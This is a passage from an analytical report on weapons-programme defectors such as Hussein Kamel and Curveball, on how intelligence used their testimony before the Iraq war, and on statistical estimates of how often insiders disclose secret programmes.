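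Kamel contradicted himself about when the biological weapons were destroyed, saying first that it was after the inspectors arrived, then before, and then in the month they came. UNSCOM did not yet accept his claim, and in October it still could not rule out hidden stocks of VX. But the claim matches what Iraq was saying about 1991, and Kamel had nothing to gain by clearing a government he wanted to bring down. Saddam had said the same two months earlier, in a recorded meeting on 19 June. According to the summary of the Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein Meeting with Ba’ath Party Members* (1995), he stated that Iraq possessed no biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. He was speaking to party members, though, and may have wanted them to repeat it.

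### How much would have come out anyway

| | What inspectors had by early August 1995 | What they had by October |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | An offensive programme making two agents; Iraq denied filling weapons | 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads; more agents and more sites |
| VX nerve agent | Laboratory work only, April 1987 to September 1988 | Industrial production, May 1985 to December 1990 |
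| Missiles | 89 destroyed by Iraq in 1991; no home-made engines | 83 destroyed; Iraqi-made engines; designs with ranges up to 3,000 km |
| Nuclear | Several uranium enrichment projects | The 1990 plan to make a bomb out of reactor fuel |

The inspectors needed Kamel least on the biological programme, though his name is linked above all with it. They had already worked out that it existed and forced Iraq to admit it. They also suspected weaponisation, and had told Iraqi officials in July that the question was still open. When he defected, UNSCOM was checking Iraq's August declaration against suppliers' records. Without him, it might well have proved in time that Iraq had filled weapons, but establishing how many would have been much harder. Four years later, the count still depended largely on Iraqi statements.

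Kamel's defection probably made more difference to missiles and chemical weapons, where UNSCOM thought it had nearly finished. In June it had been confident that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's chemical weapons, and it had "essentially completed" its accounting for missiles. Ekeus had told Aziz that the remaining uncertainties were no longer significant for judging whether Iraq had met its obligations. UNSCOM was wrong about both. Iraq itself disclosed its home-made missile engines during Ekeus's August visit, shortly before he got the farm papers. The papers exposed the mistake on chemical weapons. They indicated, among other things, that the chemical weapons establishment had left at least $100 million of purchases undeclared. UNSCOM called getting the papers, along with Iraq's admission that it had kept some, one of the most significant breakthroughs in its four years in Iraq.

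UNSCOM also reported that, until that August visit, Iraq had mostly given new information about missiles only when there were clear signs that the inspectors already had it from another source. In the September talks on chemical weapons, Iraqi officials likewise first insisted that their March declaration was complete, then conceded points that the inspectors could document. So without the papers, the VX programme would probably have stayed hidden for much longer. Saddam might also have carried out his threat to end cooperation on 31 August. He might have been bluffing, because Iraq badly wanted sanctions lifted and the Council was unlikely to reward him for throwing out the inspectors, but the men at the May meeting were inclined to try it.

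The new Iraqi statements changed the nuclear findings least. The IAEA judged that the statements, if true, did not substantially alter the conclusions it had already given the Council. That probably reflects how much its inspectors had found since 1991, though the IAEA was also judging its own earlier work.

UNSCOM's account has the same weakness. In October UNSCOM credited its scientists with detecting the secret biological programme while they were setting up the monitoring of Iraqi industry. This is true, but it leaves out the years before late 1994, when, by Aziz's account, UNSCOM had dropped the subject. SIPRI asked how Iraq had kept the programme secret through four years of unusually strong inspections, backed by sanctions and a surveillance aircraft, in a country that had just lost a war. Iraq was still not fully truthful after Kamel's defection in August. In a further report that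 December (United Nations, 1995), UNSCOM expressed some disappointment that Iraq's new declarations were "not close to meeting" its requirements.

### Why he left, and what happened to him

Kamel told the inspectors that he first thought of leaving when Saddam massed troops near Basra, apparently in the autumn of 1994, and looked ready to invade Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. He considered resigning but decided that he could not work against the regime from inside Iraq. He complained that the country's leaders cared only about themselves while the people grew poorer, and said that he had taken no part in their wrongdoing and had lived quietly, without tea, coffee, cigarettes or alcohol.

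Most of this does not match the recordings. Three months before he fled, Kamel was among those urging Saddam to defy the UN, and he knew in detail how Iraq had falsified its declarations. He may have been hiding his real opinions, as anyone planning to escape from Saddam would have had to. But the Wilson Center's *The Saddam Files*, a guide to captured Iraqi records, gives a simpler reason for his defection. He and his brother, Saddam Kamel, were in an escalating feud with Saddam Hussein's sons, Uday and Qusay. The brothers had each married a daughter of Saddam Hussein, and they took their wives with them to Jordan.

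Kamel clearly hoped to replace his father-in-law. He cooperated with the CIA, called publicly for Saddam's overthrow and looked for backers. Neither the Iraqi opposition nor foreign governments took much interest in a man who had run much of the regime's arms industry and belonged to Saddam's family. He had told Ekeus that every Iraqi knew him as a "doer", and it must have galled him that so few wanted his help.

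Kamel wrote two letters by hand to Saddam, begging for forgiveness and permission to return to Iraq. Saddam, who wanted his daughters back, agreed. Four days before his death, Kamel spoke about a letter he had written, in a recording described by The Independent. He and his brother returned in February 1996, and the authorities quickly separated them from their wives and made them divorce.

A few days later gunmen surrounded the brothers' house. The captured records include the papers of an Iraqi commission that reported on the attack. Officers of the General Security Directorate, who had not been told of it in advance, heard the gunfire and hurried to the scene. They recognised Uday, Qusay and Ali Hassan al-Majid, another member of the ruling family, among the attackers. Another security service ordered the officers to stand down because this was "a tribal matter". Both brothers were killed,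 and the house was demolished the next day.

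## Iraqi informants who misled, and the part of Kamel's account left out, 1995–2004

In the months before the March 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British leaders often cited Hussein Kamel's defection as evidence that Saddam Hussein was still hiding banned weapons. They did not mention that Kamel, who had been dead for seven years, had told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed those weapons. American intelligence agencies were also relying on newer informants, some of whom had invented what they reported.

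### What the speeches said about Kamel

On 26 August 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney told a veterans' convention that Saddam had resumed his efforts to get nuclear weapons, and that the government had learned this partly from "the firsthand testimony of defectors", including Saddam's son-in-law, Kamel (White House, *Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention*, 2002). Kamel left Iraq in August 1995, so he could not have known about anything that happened later. In his interview that month, the IAEA's Maurizio Zifferero asked him whether any nuclear work was continuing. According to UNSCOM's note, he answered, "no, but blueprints are still there on microfiches".

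The remark in the interview that comes closest to supporting Cheney concerns a new site called Sodash, where workers had dug up buried equipment. Kamel said the equipment came from the old magnet project, which inspectors already knew about, and that he had not known it was there. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the official British investigation of the war, describes Sodash as a nuclear project unknown to the inspectors. That goes a little further than the interview note, in which Kamel never explains what the site was for.

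Cheney also used Kamel to argue against sending inspectors back. He said they had been about to close the chemical and missile files in spring 1995, which was roughly true, and that defections had often revealed more than inspections. He left out the biological programme, which the inspectors had largely worked out for themselves.

President Bush (2002) gave his *Address to the Nation on Iraq From Cincinnati, Ohio* on 7 October, days before Congress voted on the use of force. He said that after the head of Iraq's military industries defected, the regime had to admit to producing more than 30,000 litres of anthrax and other agents. He added that inspectors thought the real amount was two to four times larger, and called it "a massive stockpile" that nobody had accounted for. Iraq had indeed admitted to making about 30,000 litres before the Gulf War. But that figure was for past production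 and did not show how much remained, and the defector had told inspectors that nothing was left.

Secretary of State Powell (2003) was more careful about Kamel when he addressed the Security Council on 5 February. He said, accurately, that Iraq had admitted to making four tons of the nerve agent VX only after inspectors collected documents as a result of Kamel's defection. Shortly before that, he had said that the United States had no evidence from Iraq that it had destroyed its chemical weapons. He probably meant records or remains, but his audience had no way of knowing that Kamel claimed to have ordered the weapons destroyed.

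### The *Newsweek* report and the CIA's denial

Later that month John Barry of *Newsweek* obtained UNSCOM's note of the interview and reported Kamel's statement that Iraq had destroyed its weapons of mass destruction. Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed Its Wmds* (2003) summarises his article. Barry wrote that Kamel had told the same story to the CIA and to British intelligence, and that the inspectors had kept it quiet so that they could bluff Saddam into disclosing more. Bill Harlow, the CIA's spokesman, told Reuters, "It is incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue." Most American news organisations ignored the story.

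Harlow's denial was false if he meant the UN interview, because according to the note, Kamel said several times that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Harlow may have meant only that Kamel had not told the CIA, which is harder to check. But British officials, at least, knew of the claim. Tim Dowse, who ran the British government's intelligence assessments staff from 2003 to 2009, told the Iraq Inquiry that Kamel had said Iraq destroyed its chemical weapons immediately after the Gulf War.

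Barry's explanation for the inspectors' silence is plausible. Baghdad was still handing over papers in the autumn of 1995, and publishing Kamel's statement that nothing remained would have weakened UNSCOM's position. But the note stayed secret for over seven years, so when politicians began to quote Kamel, nobody outside the UN and a few governments could check what he had said.

### Reasons to doubt Kamel, and the answer in 2004

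Officials had some grounds for discounting Kamel's claim. Dowse said there was some doubt whether Kamel was as well placed to know about chemical weapons as about biological ones. This seems backwards, since Kamel said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself, but he kept forgetting the names of the biological agents.

A better reason to doubt Kamel was that he might still be hiding something. He had helped run the deception for years, and parts of his interview were wrong or contradictory. When Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM told him that inspectors could find no trace of the destruction, Kamel said they had already found the burial place. He also hoped to replace Saddam, so he might not have wanted to give up Iraq's weapons.

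Kamel's evidence was also seven years old by 2002. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, and nothing he said in 1995 could show what Iraq had done since. Bush, Cheney or Powell could have quoted him in full and reasonably argued that Iraq had used the blueprints to start again, but they would have needed evidence of new production.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country and questioned its scientists. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, had destroyed its biological weapons soon after the Gulf War and had not resumed making either. It also found that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. According to the group, he ordered Kamel to destroy the biological weapons because the inspections were more intrusive than he had expected. Kamel had given much the same reason in Amman, telling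 the inspectors, "You are very effective in Iraq."

So Kamel was right on the question that mattered most in 2003, but governments had taken a different lesson from him. Dowse said that Kamel had exposed an organised campaign of deception directed from the top, and that this "very much coloured our approach thereafter". Analysts who had underestimated Iraq before 1991 now expected it to hide things well, and tended to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that it had. This made them receptive to an Iraqi in Germany who described mobile weapons plants.

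### Curveball

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany. He said Iraq had put biological weapons plants on trucks to evade the inspectors, that he had supervised one of them, and that an accident there in 1998 had killed 12 technicians. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Germany's intelligence service controlled him and passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The DIA circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

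The Germans would not let the CIA question Curveball, saying that he refused to speak to Americans and did not know English. One American did meet him before the war, in May 2000. A Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA went to look for signs that Curveball had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The results were inconclusive, but the visitor noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and had a terrible hangover. CIA supervisors received these observations in an email on 4 February 2003, the day before Powell's speech.

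Nobody in the American government took responsibility for checking his reliability. The DIA unit that handled his reports saw itself as a "conduit" and left that to analysts. The Senate Intelligence Committee later called this a "serious lapse". CIA analysts found his descriptions detailed and technically sound, and American contractors confirmed that a plant built to his design would work. But in 2001, two foreign intelligence services noticed that satellite pictures of a site he had described showed a wall across the route his trucks supposedly took. The analysts dismissed this, speculating that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

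In April 2002 a second foreign service also warned the CIA that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of people it would normally consider fabricators, although it still believed much of his story. That autumn a CIA division chief asked a German official over lunch for access to Curveball. By the division chief's account, the official said Curveball was "crazy", had had a nervous breakdown and might be inventing things, and that Germany would deny these doubts if anyone asked. The division chief passed this on but did not think it very important, because he assumed the agency had plenty of other evidence.

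On 19 December one of his officers argued with the CIA's leading analyst on the subject. The officer said nobody had properly checked Curveball, that his story had improved over time, and that he had become less helpful once he had the right to stay in Germany. The analyst replied that another source supported Curveball, and won the argument. An official then wrote in a summary of the meeting that American intelligence had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review". On 27 January 2003 the CIA's office in Germany reported that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information.

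These doubts became milder as they moved up the agency, especially in writing, and they never reached Powell. The division chief said that he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, in person, and its director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before the speech. Both denied it. McLaughlin wrote that he would never have let Powell use the material if he had known that its source was probably a fabricator. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* reported that the presidential commission investigating these events interviewed neither Curveball nor his German handlers, so the account of the lunch conversation rests mainly on American memories. The handlers told the newspaper that his information was vague and mostly second-hand, and that they had made clear they could not verify it.

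### Four sources that were mostly one

Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories, with perhaps 18 trucks between them. He described Curveball as an eyewitness and said three other people supported his account: a civil engineer who had confirmed that such plants existed, a source who had described them on trailers and railway wagons, and a defected army major who had reported mobile research laboratories.

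Each of the three had supplied a single report on mobile plants, while Curveball had provided about 100 of the agencies' roughly 103. The DIA warned in May 2002 that the major was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report, and analysts were using it again by July. A DIA official who knew about the warning attended two meetings to check Powell's text, but did not realise that the passage about the laboratories came from the major. The civil engineer contradicted his own report in October 2003.

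The National Security Archive notes that both the presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb and the Senate Intelligence Committee traced Powell's claim mainly to Curveball. His influence extended beyond biological weapons. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times said that much of the agencies' confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons was based on their confidence about its biological ones.

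After the invasion, American investigators interviewed Curveball's former supervisors, who said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret project began. The supposed designers of the plants had never heard of him. Travel records showed that he was not in Iraq when he said the 1998 accident happened. Two trailers that the CIA presented as mobile weapons plants almost certainly made hydrogen. When the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports in May. In 2011 he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had made the story up.

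### Hamza and al-Haideri

In his Cincinnati speech, Bush said that in 1998, information from a high-ranking Iraqi nuclear engineer who had defected revealed that Saddam had ordered his nuclear programme to continue. The official text identifies the engineer as Khidir Hamza. Bush also cited Kamel in the speech, though Kamel had told the UN that Hamza was "a professional liar".

According to UNSCOM's note, Hamza's name came up in Amman because Zifferero linked him to the faxed document on the nuclear programme that both the IAEA and Kamel considered a forgery. Kamel said that Hamza had worked for him, had been useless and was always looking for promotion. These insults do not show that Hamza forged anything. Kamel's remark that Hamza had already left Iraq is more useful, because it means that anything Hamza said about the nuclear programme after August 1995 was second-hand at best. He might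 have heard of an earlier order to continue, but the Iraq Survey Group found no concerted effort to restart the programme after 1991.

Adnan al-Haideri came forward through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam. In December 2001 the *New York Times* reported his claim that he had worked on secret weapons sites in wells, in private villas and under a Baghdad hospital. The White House repeated the claim in September 2002. In 2004 the Knight Ridder newspapers reported that American officials had taken him back to Iraq, where he could not identify any such site.

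The exile group, which many people have blamed for misleading the United States about Iraq, did supply informants who made things up, including the major in Powell's speech. But the CIA found no evidence that the group had coached Curveball, and judged that its sources had a negligible effect on the agencies' overall conclusions. The CIA had its own mistakes to explain, but the numbers of reports support its judgement in the case of the mobile plants.

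### Telling good testimony from bad

An insider's access is the first thing to establish, because it limits what they can know. Israel's embassy confirmed that Vanunu had worked at Dimona. American investigators did not speak to Curveball's former supervisors until after the invasion, and Iraq's government would have been unlikely to help them before it.

An insider's details are useful when outsiders can check them. Visitors to Stepnogorsk found the huge fermenters that Alibek's account of his old plant implied. Curveball's account failed a similar test in 2001 because of the wall, but analysts who already expected Iraq to deceive them explained the result away. The contractors' test was much weaker, since it showed only that someone could build a plant on a truck.

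Documents and photographs help only if someone examines them. Vanunu's photographs gave Theodore Taylor something to judge besides Vanunu's word. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers that purported to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The State Department soon doubted them, but the CIA had still not tested them when Bush mentioned African uranium in his State of the Union address in January 2003. IAEA staff saw at once that the papers were forged. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", a date that fell on a Friday.

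Supporting sources should be independent, and someone should have tested each of them. Two later defectors supported Pasechnik's account, and then so did the Russian government, which had no wish to agree with him. Curveball's supporting sources were a known fabricator and two people who had each supplied a single report.

An informant's motives are best judged separately for each claim. Curveball wanted asylum, and a dramatic story helped him get it. Kamel had no motive to claim falsely that Saddam had kept no weapons, but he did have a motive to deny his own part in the 1990 plan to make a bomb.

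Experts also need to question the insider directly and at length. The British questioned Pasechnik for months, while Kamel's three-hour interview in Amman left his contradictions about dates unresolved. The CIA did not interview Curveball directly until a year after the invasion.

| Test | Vanunu | Pasechnik | Alibek | Kamel | Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-hand access | Yes, in the plutonium plant | Yes, as an institute's director | Yes, until 1992 | Yes, as head of the programmes | No, lost his job in 1995 |
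| Details checked | Most plutonium figures fitted | Fitted British intelligence | Stepnogorsk plant confirmed | Enrichment site fitted IAEA suspicions | Wall blocked the trucks' route |
| Documents or photographs | About 60 photographs | None public | None public | None of his own | None known |
| Independent sources | Perrin, on the plant but not its output | Two defectors, then Russia | Many, but not on the smallpox missile | Iraq Survey Group, on destruction | Three, one a known fabricator |
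| Motive | Alarm at the weapons | Disgust; little reason to exaggerate | Little reason to exaggerate in 1992, more later | Wanted power; destruction claim did not help him | Wanted asylum |
| Expert questioning | Weeks, by a reporter and a physicist | Months, by British specialists | Debriefed by American officials | Three hours, by UN experts | By Germans only, until 2004 |

Kamel is the hardest of the five to judge. An official who wanted a single verdict on him might reasonably have called him unreliable, but would then have dismissed his most accurate statement along with his evasions. The officials who cited him in speeches in 2002 and 2003 made a different mistake. They treated him as reliable on Iraq's deception but ignored what he said about the destruction of its weapons.

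## How often insiders speak: the record counted

Vanunu, Pasechnik, Alibek and Kamel spoke, but tens of thousands of people who worked on the same programmes did not. Counting those who stayed silent gives a rough idea of how rare such disclosures are.

### The four cases side by side

| | Vanunu, Israel | Pasechnik, Soviet Union | Alibek, Soviet Union | Kamel, Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years hidden | 22 (1964–1986) | 16 (1973–1989) | 19 (1973–1992), though London and Washington knew the outline from 1989 | 9 (1986–1995), four of them under UN inspection |
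| People involved | About 2,700 at Dimona, of whom about 150 worked in the plutonium plant | About 32,000 in Biopreparat | Over 60,000 in the whole programme | No reliable total |
| Insider's rank | Technician | Director of an institute | Deputy head of Biopreparat | Head of the military industries |
| Evidence carried | About 60 photographs, and notes | Memory | Memory | Memory |
| Recipient | A newspaper | The British government | The American government | UN inspectors and the CIA |
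| What outsiders already knew | That Israel almost certainly had a few dozen bombs at most | Suspicions, with few details | That the programme existed, and much about Biopreparat | That Iraq had made biological agents; it denied filling weapons |
| What changed | Estimates of the arsenal rose several-fold; Israeli policy did not change | Private protests, then visits to four sites | A fuller picture of the programme's size and structure | Iraq admitted to filled weapons and handed over papers |
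| Price paid | Kidnapping, 18 years in prison, restrictions ever since | Exile | Exile, then a career in biodefence | Death, after he went home |

The years run from the start of the hidden work to the insider's disclosure. For Dimona, they run from the reactor's start-up in about 1964, because the earlier construction was partly public.

Vanunu's disclosure changed estimates of Israel's arsenal most. Hersh (2018, first published in 1991) reported in *The Samson Option* that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency were still estimating in the early 1980s that Israel had 24 to 30 warheads. After the disclosure, a special intelligence unit at the Livermore weapons laboratory studied Vanunu's statements and photographs, and a former White House official told Hersh that the unit debated only the arsenal's size. *Israel's nuclear ambiguity*, written soon after Vanunu spoke out, called the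 revelations "not entirely new" but noted that, unlike earlier information, they came from an identifiable source. That matters because outsiders can question a named person and check where he worked.

He was also the lowest-ranking of the four and the only one who carried physical evidence out. He probably needed it more than the others did, because a newspaper had no intelligence files to check his story against, whereas the British could check Pasechnik's against ten years of their own.

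Pasechnik's information had one early public effect. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*, the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention in its 1990 report to Congress on arms control compliance, and again at a 1991 conference on the Convention. At the time, the evidence, much of it supplied by Pasechnik, was still secret, as was his name.

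*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers whistleblowers in other fields, with 30 cases picked at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers, most of them American, between 1978 and 2020. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it lasted a median of three years, and the longest quarter lasted eight years or more. All four weapons programmes stayed hidden for longer than eight years. How long wrongdoing lasts is not quite the same as how long it stays hidden, but the difference strengthens the contrast, because wrongdoing can continue after someone exposes it.

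The weapons insiders also took far longer to act. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers in the sample first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, and half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation. Vanunu worked at Dimona for nine years, and Alibek told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* that he had developed biological weapons for nearly twenty. Neither man had anyone inside to report to, and speaking to anyone outside was a crime.

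Between 57 and 67 per cent of the people in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. The two weapons insiders who ended up back under their governments' control, one by kidnapping and one by choice, were punished most severely. Pasechnik and Alibek escaped punishment by living in countries that wanted what they knew.

### Estimating a rate

Suppose that each person in a secret programme has the same small chance, λ (lambda), of disclosing it in any given year, whatever their colleagues do. With N people over t years, the expected number of disclosures is λ multiplied by N and by t. The chance that at least one person has spoken by then is

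P = 1 − exp(−λNt)

where exp(−λNt) is the chance that nobody has. The product Nt is a number of person-years. If the first disclosure came after Nt person-years, the best single estimate of λ is 1 divided by Nt.

Hersh wrote that 150 of Dimona's 2,700 employees worked in Machon 2, the underground plutonium plant. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, also gives a staff of 2,700, but both figures may come from Vanunu, so their agreement is weak evidence. Over 22 years, 2,700 people make 59,400 person-years, and λ is about 1.7 in 100,000. Counting only the 150 in Machon 2 gives 3,300 person-years and a λ of about 3 in 10,000, 18 times higher.

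Alibek testified that he had overseen about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities at Biopreparat. NTI puts the staff at 30,000 to 40,000, and Pasechnik had said 25,000. Brezhnev set up the organisation by decree in 1973 and Pasechnik defected in October 1989, so 15 years is a fair estimate of how long it was actually working. Multiplying 32,000 by 15 gives 480,000 person-years and a λ of about 2 in a million. The choice of staff figure hardly matters, since 25,000 gives 2.7 in a million and 40,000 gives 1.7.

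Who counts as an insider matters much more. NTI puts the number of key scientists and engineers at about 9,000. At the Vector institute, only 30 of the 4,200 staff had clearance for the offensive work. If the same share held throughout Biopreparat, which is a guess, about 230 people had clearance and λ is 3 in 10,000, the same as in the Dimona plutonium plant.

One event is very little to base a rate on, but the same formula gives a range of plausible values. If λNt were as low as 0.025, the chance of a disclosure by the date it happened would have been only one in 40, and if λNt were as high as 3.7, the chance of the secret lasting that long would have been only one in 40. Values between these two fit the record reasonably well.

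| People counted | Person-years | Disclosures per million person-years | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona, all 2,700 staff | 59,400 | 17 | 0.4 to 62 |
| Dimona, 150 in the plutonium plant | 3,300 | 300 | 8 to 1,100 |
| Biopreparat, all 32,000 staff | 480,000 | 2 | 0.05 to 8 |
| Biopreparat, 9,000 key scientists and engineers | 135,000 | 7 | 0.2 to 27 |
| Biopreparat, about 230 cleared staff (a guess) | 3,400 | 290 | 7 to 1,100 |

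The top of each range is nearly 150 times the bottom. The all-staff rates for Dimona and Biopreparat differ by a factor of eight, but their ranges overlap, so the figures do not show that Israelis were more willing to talk than Soviet citizens. The match between the two small groups also means little, because one of them is extrapolated from a single institute.

The ranges look even wider as forecasts. At the central estimate, a secret known to 150 people has a 50% chance of lasting about 15 years. At the two ends of the range, that period is 4 years and 600 years.

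The estimates also depend on assumptions about N. Biopreparat did not start with 32,000 people. If its staff grew steadily from nothing, it had half as many person-years, and λ doubles to 4 in a million. At Dimona the estimated rate is probably too high, because people who leave a job still know what they saw, and Vanunu himself spoke only after he had left. If a tenth of the 150 left each year and new recruits replaced them, some 480 people would have worked at the plant by 1986. Counting the years after they left, the total would be about 6,900 person-years, which halves the rate. But the 150 did not all know the same things. According to Hersh, the plant's fifth level, where staff machined plutonium into bomb parts, was closed to Vanunu until he got hold of a key.

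### Grimes's model and its critics

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used almost the same formula to ask how long a conspiracy could last. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have needed too many people to stay secret. He called the yearly chance of a leak per person p, counted accidental leaks as well as deliberate ones, and gave the chance of exposure within t years as

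L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

When p multiplied by N is small, this gives practically the same answer as the simpler formula.

Grimes estimated p, the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year, from three American scandals. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out. PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, involved at most 30,000 people over 6 years. The Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis, involved 6,700 people over 25 years. Unsound forensic work at the FBI involved 500 people over 6 years. The estimates were about 4 leaks per million person-years for both PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 for the FBI. Grimes used the lowest figure, to be as generous as possible to the conspirators. Even so, to keep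 the chance of exposure below 5 per cent, a conspiracy could have no more than 1,257 people if it had to last 10 years, or 502 if it had to last 25.

The Soviet programme fits this conclusion poorly. Even at the leak rate Grimes considered most favourable to secrecy, an organisation of 32,000 people would have had an 84 per cent chance of exposure within 15 years, and one of 65,000 a 97 per cent chance. It was therefore unlikely, though possible, that the programme would stay secret as long as it did. The likeliest explanation is that far fewer people knew the secret. Grimes wrote that only people with adequate knowledge of a deception should count, and that secrets probably last because few people share them rather than because each person is unusually discreet.

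His formula also oddly caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, however many people take part, because the part in square brackets can never exceed 1. His results for very large conspiracies are therefore close together. He calculated that a moon-landing hoax with 411,000 participants would have a 95 per cent chance of failing within 3.7 years, and a hidden cancer cure with 714,000 within 3.2 years. With the simpler formula and the same rate, the cancer conspiracy would have the same chance of failing within about a year.

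Readers soon found a more serious mistake. Grimes had also modelled secrets whose keepers die off or disappear, and in those cases his curves for the chance of exposure rose to a peak and then fell. Jonathan Jones, posting on the journal's website as nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that this is impossible, because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. Grimes had put a changing number of people into a formula that works only for a fixed number.

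Five weeks after publication, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk year by year. In his example of 5,000 conspirators whose number halves every ten years, the original formula gave a chance of exposure that peaked at 12 per cent after 14 years. With the corrected formula, the chance keeps climbing towards about 30 per cent. He later restated the corrected model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. His critics agreed that the error did not affect his main results, because those assumed a constant number of people.

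Other objections do affect them. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, complained that the staff numbers were guesses. The 30,000 for PRISM was the NSA's entire workforce, but the number of people involved might have been in the hundreds or even tens. This is a strong objection because the leak rate depends heavily on the staff number. If 500 people at the NSA had known about PRISM, its leak rate would have been the same as the FBI's, since both secrets lasted six years. Robbins also thought the low rate was absurd, given how much people gossip. That is less persuasive, because Grimes counted only leaks big enough to end a conspiracy, and most gossip doesn't end one.

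Richard Tol, an economist, argued on the journal's site that the paper's mathematics was textbook material, so its contribution lay in its data. He added that three observations were too few to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, replied that three estimates of p were better than none. Both were right, and the weapons cases add only two more, equally poor estimates. Tuskegee is also a doubtful example of a secret, since the researchers had reported on their untreated patients in medical journals for decades.

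The weapons record raises another problem for both formulas. Grimes assumed that a single leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. Informants told American officials about Dimona's plutonium plant in 1967, and Soviet sources described the Sverdlovsk cover-up in 1980, but neither disclosure settled the matter. The 1.7 in 100,000 for Dimona therefore measures how often someone spoke and was believed. People may have spoken without result more often than that.

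### Programmes that no insider exposed

All these estimates start from secrets that came out. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compared this to judging toupees by the ones you notice, which are the bad ones. Grimes acknowledged that using only exposed conspiracies might make his rates too high, but thought his other, cautious assumptions outweighed this. Beri and Baker's sample has a similar problem because it contains only successful disclosures. Looking at weapons programmes that came to light in other ways is a partial remedy.

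South Africa is the clearest case of insiders keeping quiet, because no one who had worked on its nuclear bombs went to the press. It built six between the late 1970s and 1989, then dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them in March 1993, when IAEA inspectors were already trying to account for the country's enriched uranium. Foreign governments had been suspicious since 1977, when a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert, and Hounam's 1986 article on Dimona listed South Africa among the countries suspected of developing a bomb. Dieter Gerhardt, a naval officer who spied for Moscow until his arrest in 1983, may have passed on information about the programme, though he did not work on it.

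Syria's reactor, in the desert near Deir ez-Zor, stayed secret for about six years. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in September 2007. Israeli agents had reportedly copied photographs of the reactor's interior from a Syrian official's computer. If so, the evidence was much like Vanunu's, except that the official did not mean to share it. Some reports also credit an Iranian general who disappeared in Turkey in early 2007, but he would have been an outsider to the Syrian project.

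Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. That October, Western officials had stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. An insider helped, but he worked in the supply chain rather than in Libya's own programme. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who worked for the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, later said he had passed information to the CIA.

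In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group credited its own network inside the country. Others believe that a foreign intelligence service, probably Israel's, gave it the information, and American agencies were reportedly already watching Natanz. The group described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel, but outside analysts later worked out from satellite images that it was for enriching uranium. Someone who had worked there would probably have known that, so the mistake is slight evidence against a well-placed insider, though the group could also have garbled an accurate report.

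A programme with no disclosure lowers the rate, because it adds person-years but no event. The number of South Africans who knew about the bombs is uncertain, but if 500 people knew for 15 years, they would add 7,500 person-years to the 3,300 for Dimona's plutonium plant. That would make one disclosure in 10,800 person-years, or about 9 in 100,000, less than a third of the rate for Dimona alone. Including Syria, which had no known volunteer, would lower the rate further, as would programmes that are still secret, which nobody can count.

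A single event inside a known programme can also go unreported. In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, Kazakhstan. NTI says the outbreak was reportedly the result of a Soviet field test on an island in the Aral Sea, and that Western intelligence agencies seem not to have heard of the outbreak at the time. Doctors, patients' families and health officials must have known about the disease, but few of them would have known about the test.

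The record is also biased in the other direction. Intelligence agencies protect informants who stay in place, so insiders who spoke only to a foreign government and never defected are mostly missing from it. The unnamed sources of 1967 may have included some. Insiders could be telling somebody outside much more often than the public learns.

### Mirzayanov and the years after 1989

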